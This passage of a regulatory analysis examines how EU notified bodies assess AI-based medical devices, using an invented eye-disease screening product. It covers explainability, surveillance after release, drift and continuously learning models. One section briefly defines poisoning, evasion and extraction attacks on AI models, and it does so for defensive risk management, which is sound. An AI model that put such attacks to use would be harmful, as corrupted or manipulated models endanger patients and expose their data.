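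These reviews cover only evidence that hospitals and patients can read. Notified bodies also see confidential files, so a product without publications may still have been tested well. But ten of the 35 eye devices were in class I, the lowest risk class, so a notified body may never have checked them. Rule 11 would put most such software in a higher class today, so these devices were probably approved under the older rules.

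### Can an explanation show that the model is right?

Team-NB and IG-NB ask to what extent the results are "based on causal relationships (explainable AI)". The phrase conflates causality with explainability. Explanation methods describe how a model arrives at its output, which may have nothing to do with what causes the disease. A good diagnostic model often relies on the disease's effects. Bleeding in the retina, for example, is a result of diabetes and a valid sign for software to use. If the invented manufacturer edited the bleeding out of a photograph, the output might change to "do not refer", but the patient's disease would be unchanged.

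Explanations can also point to features that have no connection with the disease, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show with a simple example. Applied to the eye, it runs as follows. A program measures how dark a spot looks, but bright lighting makes every spot look paler. The measured darkness is then the true signal minus the lighting:

measured darkness = disease signal − lighting

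The best model adds the lighting back:

disease signal = measured darkness + lighting

Both inputs have the same weight in this model, so a method that judges importance by weight ranks the lighting as high as the spot. But the lighting alone can't be used to tell who is ill. It improves the prediction by removing noise from the other input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

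This undermines several of the techniques that the notified bodies want manufacturers to consider, particularly for tabular data. These techniques show which features drove a decision, how the features would have to change to produce a different prediction, or how strongly predictions depend on each feature. Haufe and colleagues list common methods of all three kinds that assign importance to suppressor variables, including SHAP and LIME. Simple models have the same problem, as the very simple model in the example above shows. When a manufacturer justifies why it did not choose "simpler and more interpretable models", it should therefore not assume that a simple model would have been easy to interpret correctly.

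Explanations can still help developers discover that a model relies on something it should ignore. Haufe and colleagues mention a case in which explanations helped researchers identify a model's reliance on a watermark in the images. The AI Act also requires that users be able to interpret the output of a high-risk system and use it appropriately. According to *Hochrisiko-KI-Anforderungen für KI-basierte Medizinprodukte* (2025), a comparison of the Act with the MDR by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, this may require explanation methods or a measure of the model's uncertainty, depending on the audience.

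A convincing explanation can make people trust a wrong result. For example, a doctor who sees a suspicious spot highlighted in colour may stop looking elsewhere. Team-NB and IG-NB account for this danger by listing misunderstood explanations among possible use errors.

On balance, explanations are worth requiring as a way to search for faults during development, but they cannot replace a test on new patients. An experiment would better show what causes the software to flag a photograph. The invented manufacturer could add a specialist's arrow to photographs of healthy eyes and see whether the software starts to flag them. If it did, the model would depend on the arrow, regardless of what a coloured map showed. Before showing explanations to doctors, the manufacturer should test whether doctors catch more errors with them than without.

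### What users learn from the instructions

The instructions for use should name the intended patients, the patients on whom the product must not be used, the requirements for the input data, the remaining risks and the factors that can reduce performance, such as the weak camera in the invented example. Team-NB and IG-NB expect details of the training data, the model and the quality criteria only "if useful". That is too lenient for the quality criteria, because a doctor who does not know the sensitivity cannot judge how reassuring a negative result is. Manufacturers will lose some of this discretion when the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices because, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes, the Act requires accuracy metrics in the instructions.

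### Attacks on the model

AI devices face the same security risks as other software, as well as some specific to AI. In a poisoning attack, someone manipulates the training data or a pretrained component so that the model learns something false. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the trained model produces a wrong output. In an extraction attack, someone uses access to a model to copy it or to recover information about its training data, which may include patient data.

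These weaknesses are hard to repair. Most conventional attacks exploit a mistake in the code, which a programmer can find and correct, but Team-NB and IG-NB point out that attacks on AI usually exploit properties of the algorithm itself. A neural network's behaviour results from a very large number of learned values, so there is no single faulty line to replace. The manufacturer may have to retrain the network and then test it again, in case retraining has made it worse at finding disease.

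The manufacturer should identify which of these attacks apply to its device, assess them in its risk management and define countermeasures. It should also document where it looks for new threats. Suggested sources are the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and MAUDE, the American database of reported device problems. Two further questions concern hardening the algorithms against manipulated inputs and reviewing the whole infrastructure and supply chain, including cloud services. For the invented device, the supply chain probably deserves the most attention, because a corrupted public dataset or pretrained network could affect every patient, while an attacker would gain little from altering one photograph.

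Küfner, Rad and colleagues (2023) cover general security in a separate IG-NB questionnaire, *Cybersecurity for Medical Devices*. They ask for a diagram of the system with all its interfaces, a systematic threat model, a security risk analysis, a list of third-party software components and a report on penetration testing, in which skilled, independent testers try to break in. They also insist that manufacturers build protection into the device rather than leave it to the user.

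For AI security, Küfner and colleagues refer readers to the AI questionnaire. Neither document contains an explicit instruction to attack one's own model and report the outcome, although penetration tests should cover "all applicable attack vectors". The invented manufacturer should include the model in those tests, because otherwise it would have no evidence that its hardening works.

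## What must be watched after release, and may the model go on learning?

A notified body certifies a model on evidence collected before the model is sold. Afterwards, doctors buy new cameras and see different patients, and specialists revise their criteria, so even a locked model, which changes only when the manufacturer updates it, can become less reliable. The MDR requires post-market surveillance, which is the planned collection and evaluation of information on a device in use. Team-NB and IG-NB devote eleven questions to it in their questionnaire.

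The questions about release begin with installation. The manufacturer should describe how it ensures that customers receive only the intended files in the intended version, and how installers know which version is the latest. It should also state the minimum hardware and network requirements and be able to reach users quickly. Mix-ups are easy to miss with AI because two versions of a model can look identical on screen. If the invented manufacturer delivered an old model with the threshold for a new one, its eye-disease software would run normally but flag the wrong patients.

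### What goes into the surveillance plan

The plan should specify which data the manufacturer will collect, including data on adverse medical effects, changes in users' behaviour and foreseeable misuse. It should also state how often the manufacturer will check whether the device is still state of the art. For each quality criterion, the manufacturer needs a threshold at which it will act, in particular by reassessing the balance of risk and benefit. Team-NB and IG-NB let the manufacturer choose the thresholds but want them stated in the plan. This is sensible, because a company that sets a threshold after seeing poor results will be tempted to choose one that those results still meet.

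Misuse seldom produces an error message. A practice might use the invented device on children, although it is intended for adults, or a doctor might stop looking at the photographs because the software is usually right. The manufacturer could detect the first problem from the patients' ages, but would have to ask or observe doctors to detect the second. The intended purpose can also shift gradually, for instance if practices start using a "do not refer" result to postpone appointments for patients who already have symptoms.

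Manufacturers summarise their findings in a periodic safety update report. Under Article 86 of the MDR, they must update it at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for higher classes.

### Fewer ill patients or a worse model?

Team-NB and IG-NB ask how the manufacturer will find out whether data in the field match the expected data or the training data. For the invented device, the biggest difference is in the share of ill patients, which was 20% in the final test but is only 5% in family practices. Sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, but the positive predictive value falls from 69% to 32%. A doctor who learns that two out of three flagged patients did not need a specialist may wrongly conclude that the software has deteriorated.

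The manufacturer can investigate this without any diagnoses by monitoring how many patients the software flags. If *p* is the share of ill patients, then:

share flagged = 0.9 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8 × *p*

This gives an expected share of flagged patients of 26% for the test and 14% for the practices. The expected share cannot fall below 10%, even if very few patients are ill, because the software flags one healthy person in ten. A persistently lower share would mean that sensitivity or specificity had changed. A share of 20% could result either from more disease (12.5% of patients) or from more false alarms.

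*Marktzugang von kontinuierlich-lernenden KI-Systemen in der Medizin* (Prinz, Schreitmüller and Handorn, 2023), a recommendation from the German technology association VDE, suggests control charts for such monitoring. A control chart plots a figure over time, with limits that the figure would rarely cross by chance alone. With 1,000 patients a month and an expected share of 14%, the limits would be about 11% and 17%. A monthly share outside them would trigger an investigation.

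Missed disease is much harder to monitor, because specialists examine only the patients the software flags. Of 1,000 patients, the invented software clears 860, and five of those are ill. A specialist who regraded the photographs of 1,000 cleared patients would expect to find about six ill patients if sensitivity was still 90%, and about 17 if it had fallen to 70%. A sample of 100 would usually contain one ill patient or none at 90%, so it would prove little. None of the eleven questions mentions such a check, but without one the manufacturer can't know whether its device still finds the disease.

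### Drift in the data and in the right answer

Data drift is a change in the data a model receives, such as images from a new camera. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If ophthalmologists decided to treat a mild form of eye disease that they now only observe, the correct answer for some photographs would change from "do not refer" to "refer", although the photographs would look the same. Monitoring only the images would not detect this, so Team-NB and IG-NB also ask how often the manufacturer checks that its ground truth is current. In this case, specialists would have to relabel the test photographs, and the manufacturer would have to measure performance again.

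The retinopathy algorithm from northern India described earlier shows how large the losses can be. The invented device would flag 817 of every 950 healthy patients if its specificity fell to that algorithm's worst figure, 14%. The Indian case involved a move to a new setting rather than gradual change in one place, but a practice that switches to a camera with poorer images could suddenly face the same problem.

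### When a prediction changes the outcome

Surveillance data can also make a device look inaccurate because it works. This happens in performative prediction when doctors act on a warning and prevent what it predicted. The invented eye-disease software mostly avoids this problem because it detects disease that is already there. But suppose its manufacturer also sold a program that predicts who will lose their sight within five years. The program flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would go blind without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and save the sight of 40 of those 60. Only 20 patients go blind, so 20% of the warnings come true, although 60% would have without treatment.

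Team-NB and IG-NB list choosing another model or retraining the existing one among the possible responses. But retraining on these records makes things worse unless they show who received treatment, because the new model would warn of fewer such patients and fewer would get treatment. A control group unaffected by the program would provide the clearest evidence, but doctors can hardly withhold a useful warning from patients to create one. The manufacturer could instead observe similar patients in clinics that have not yet installed the program.

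### Withdrawing the device

Before taking a product off the market, the manufacturer should prepare a decommissioning plan. The plan covers how to uninstall the software, whether to export data and how to keep them confidential, who is responsible, and which organisations to inform. The risk file should cover the effects of the product's absence, including those on other products. For example, if the invented manufacturer switched off its software, practices that no longer employed human graders would have nobody to read their photographs.

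### What changed in the notified bodies' position

Notified bodies have long been reluctant to certify models that continue to learn from new data in use. Such learning might correct drift, and Prinz and colleagues add that it can make up for gaps in the original data and help a model cope with a wider range of inputs. In Version 4 of its questionnaire, from 2022, IG-NB called continuously learning models "dynamic AI" and locked models "static AI". Taylor Wessing describes IG-NB's position on black-box models, which do not explain how they reach a result.

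| Type of model | Earlier IG-NB position | Joint version (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Certifiable in principle | Case-by-case decision |
| Locked black box | Case-by-case decision | No separate category |
| Continuously learning | Not certifiable in principle | Not considered certifiable unless measures keep operation safe and within the documented validation |

The main change is the exception for continuously learning models, but the justification has also become more practical. IG-NB used to argue only that a system needs verification and validation. Team-NB and IG-NB now add that manufacturers of self-learning devices have found it difficult to prove conformity, and they describe their view as the current one. They still require validation before sale and still refuse by default.

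The change may be smaller than it looks in English, because Prinz and colleagues paraphrase the old position with the word *grundsätzlich*, which in German legal usage often means "as a general rule" and leaves room for exceptions. The new exception is also vague. The passage on certifiability does not name any suitable measures or mention plans for future changes. Some learning models could stay within "the scope of the validation" if that means a range of tested performance, but none could if it means one exact version of the model.

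### The case for a fixed state

The notified bodies argue from the manufacturer's duty to validate a device before selling it. The manufacturer's results apply to the model it tested, and learning generally changes how a model performs. A change that exceeds a threshold may count as significant and require a new conformity assessment before the changed device goes on the market. A model that learned every day could therefore need constant notifications and perhaps repeated certification, which Taylor Wessing consider impracticable.

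Even improvements can trigger a new assessment. Prinz and colleagues cite a 2014 guide by the Notified Body Operations Group, written under the older device directives, which classes a change to an algorithm as significant if it affects diagnosis or treatment. They also cite a proposal by Zinchenko and co-authors that treats a better detection rate as a significant change, so a model that improved its detection rate by learning would need a new assessment.

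acatech's *KI-Verordnung*, a 2025 paper from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, cites a 2022 industry survey in which certification took an average of 13 to 18 months, up from about six. Assessing a change may take less time than certifying a new product, but a model that had to wait even a few months for each approval would not be learning continuously.

### The VDE's reply

Prinz and colleagues propose an "anticipatory" conformity assessment. The manufacturer would submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the model and how the manufacturer will test each one. The notified body would assess the plan together with the original device. Only changes outside the plan would then need a new assessment.

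Prinz and colleagues argue that the MDR already permits this. Annex I requires software to be repeatable, and they conclude that this applies to the periods between changes. If the same image always had to produce the same result, every security patch that altered the software would break the rule. They also argue that a new assessment is meant to examine the risks that a change poses to patients, so repeating it adds nothing if the notified body has examined those risks in advance.

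Their example is software for emergency departments that analyses CT images of blood vessels in the brain. When it detects a possible blockage of a large vessel, it recommends that a radiologist review the images. The manufacturer plans to let the model learn from images taken with a second company's scanner during the first six months after release. Under the plan, the images must meet set criteria, and radiologists check the new scans for blockages within a fixed period. The plan also sets performance limits, with an automatic alarm and instructions for when performance falls below them. The notified body decides that the change is significant and would normally require a new assessment, but it finds the safeguards sufficient and approves the plan. If the manufacturer later used scans from an age group that the plan did not cover, it would need a new assessment.

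The argument about repeatability is convincing for a model that changes every few months, but it fails for one that changes after every patient, because there is no time to test it between changes. The argument from purpose is also limited, because a notified body can examine a procedure in advance but not the model it will produce. A test must therefore come between retraining and release. In the VDE's example, the alarm sounds only after performance has fallen in use.

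The outline for such plans in the same recommendation is stricter than the example. It requires criteria for when a retrained model needs a fuller evaluation on test data, and precautions when a manufacturer uses the same test data repeatedly. It also allows for a trial release alongside the old version.

### Planned changes in American and European law

The VDE took the idea largely from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which proposed it in 2019. An FDA plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, and changes within it need no new authorisation. According to RAPS, the agency has since adopted such plans, and manufacturers have used them more often for software than for other changes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national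 regulators coordinate their rules, has also taken up the concept.

Similarly, Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, the initial assessment covered it and the technical documentation describes it.

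In June 2025 the MDCG published guidance on how this fits with device law. The AI Act's board of member states also endorsed the guidance. The MDCG goes almost as far as the VDE, saying that such a planned change should not count as a change to the certified device under the MDR either. The manufacturer must specify the change clearly, describe the initial performance, and explain how it will validate and manage later changes. Monitoring after release is "key" for models that continue to learn. Under the AI Act, this monitoring must also cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The Act also requires organisations that use a device to monitor it and, where relevant, inform the manufacturer.

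The matter remains unsettled because the guidance is not legally binding and Article 43(4) will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The MDCG also wants planned changes to be both clearly specified and "adaptable to the device's evolving nature", two demands that are in tension. It expected later EU guidance on change plans to build on the IMDRF's work. Plattform Lernende Systeme also lists how to handle continuously learning devices as an open question in applying the AI Act.

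The joint version does not mention change plans, but it is seven months older than the MDCG's guidance, so the omission is weak evidence of how notified bodies would treat such a plan today.

### What the proposed revision would change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which is not yet law, would put change plans into the MDR and IVDR. Notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes that need no prior notification, changes that need no prior approval, and changes that need approval. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would agree on a predetermined change control plan. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects a delay before manufacturers benefit, because notified bodies would first have to update their procedures and perhaps their contracts.

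If the same proposal moves medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's annex, Article 43(4) will no longer be a direct route for planned changes, and manufacturers will depend on the new provision in device law. The TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns against removing devices from the AI Act in this way.

The European Commission would also reduce routine checks. Manufacturers would update their safety reports less often, and notified bodies could audit manufacturers only once every two years if there were no safety concerns. This is reasonable for a locked model with a good record. But a model that changed every six months could go through four versions between audits, so a notified body that approves a change plan should ask to see the test results for each version.

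### Periodic updates or learning from every patient?

"Continuous learning" can refer to two different practices. In the first, the invented manufacturer collects new photographs from family practices every six months. Two ophthalmologists label them, and the company retrains the model and tests it on patients whose data the company has never used before. It releases the new version only if sensitivity and specificity have not fallen and the results for every type of camera meet a set minimum. The model stays locked between updates, and the company can return to the previous version if something goes wrong.

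In the second, the software adjusts itself after every patient without anyone checking the result. Copies in different practices would soon differ, so no single test could cover them all. Specialists examine only flagged patients, so the software might also treat everyone else as healthy. Out of 1,000 patients, it would then learn from 860 photographs labelled healthy, five of which show disease. Those five are the kind of case it already misses, and it would learn to keep missing them. Its records would show a sensitivity of 100%, because every patient recorded as ill would be one it had flagged.

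Notified bodies have good reason to refuse a device that learns in this second way, but that reason does not apply to tested six-monthly updates. The exception in the joint version can cover these updates if reviewers accept a range of tested performance as the scope of the validation.
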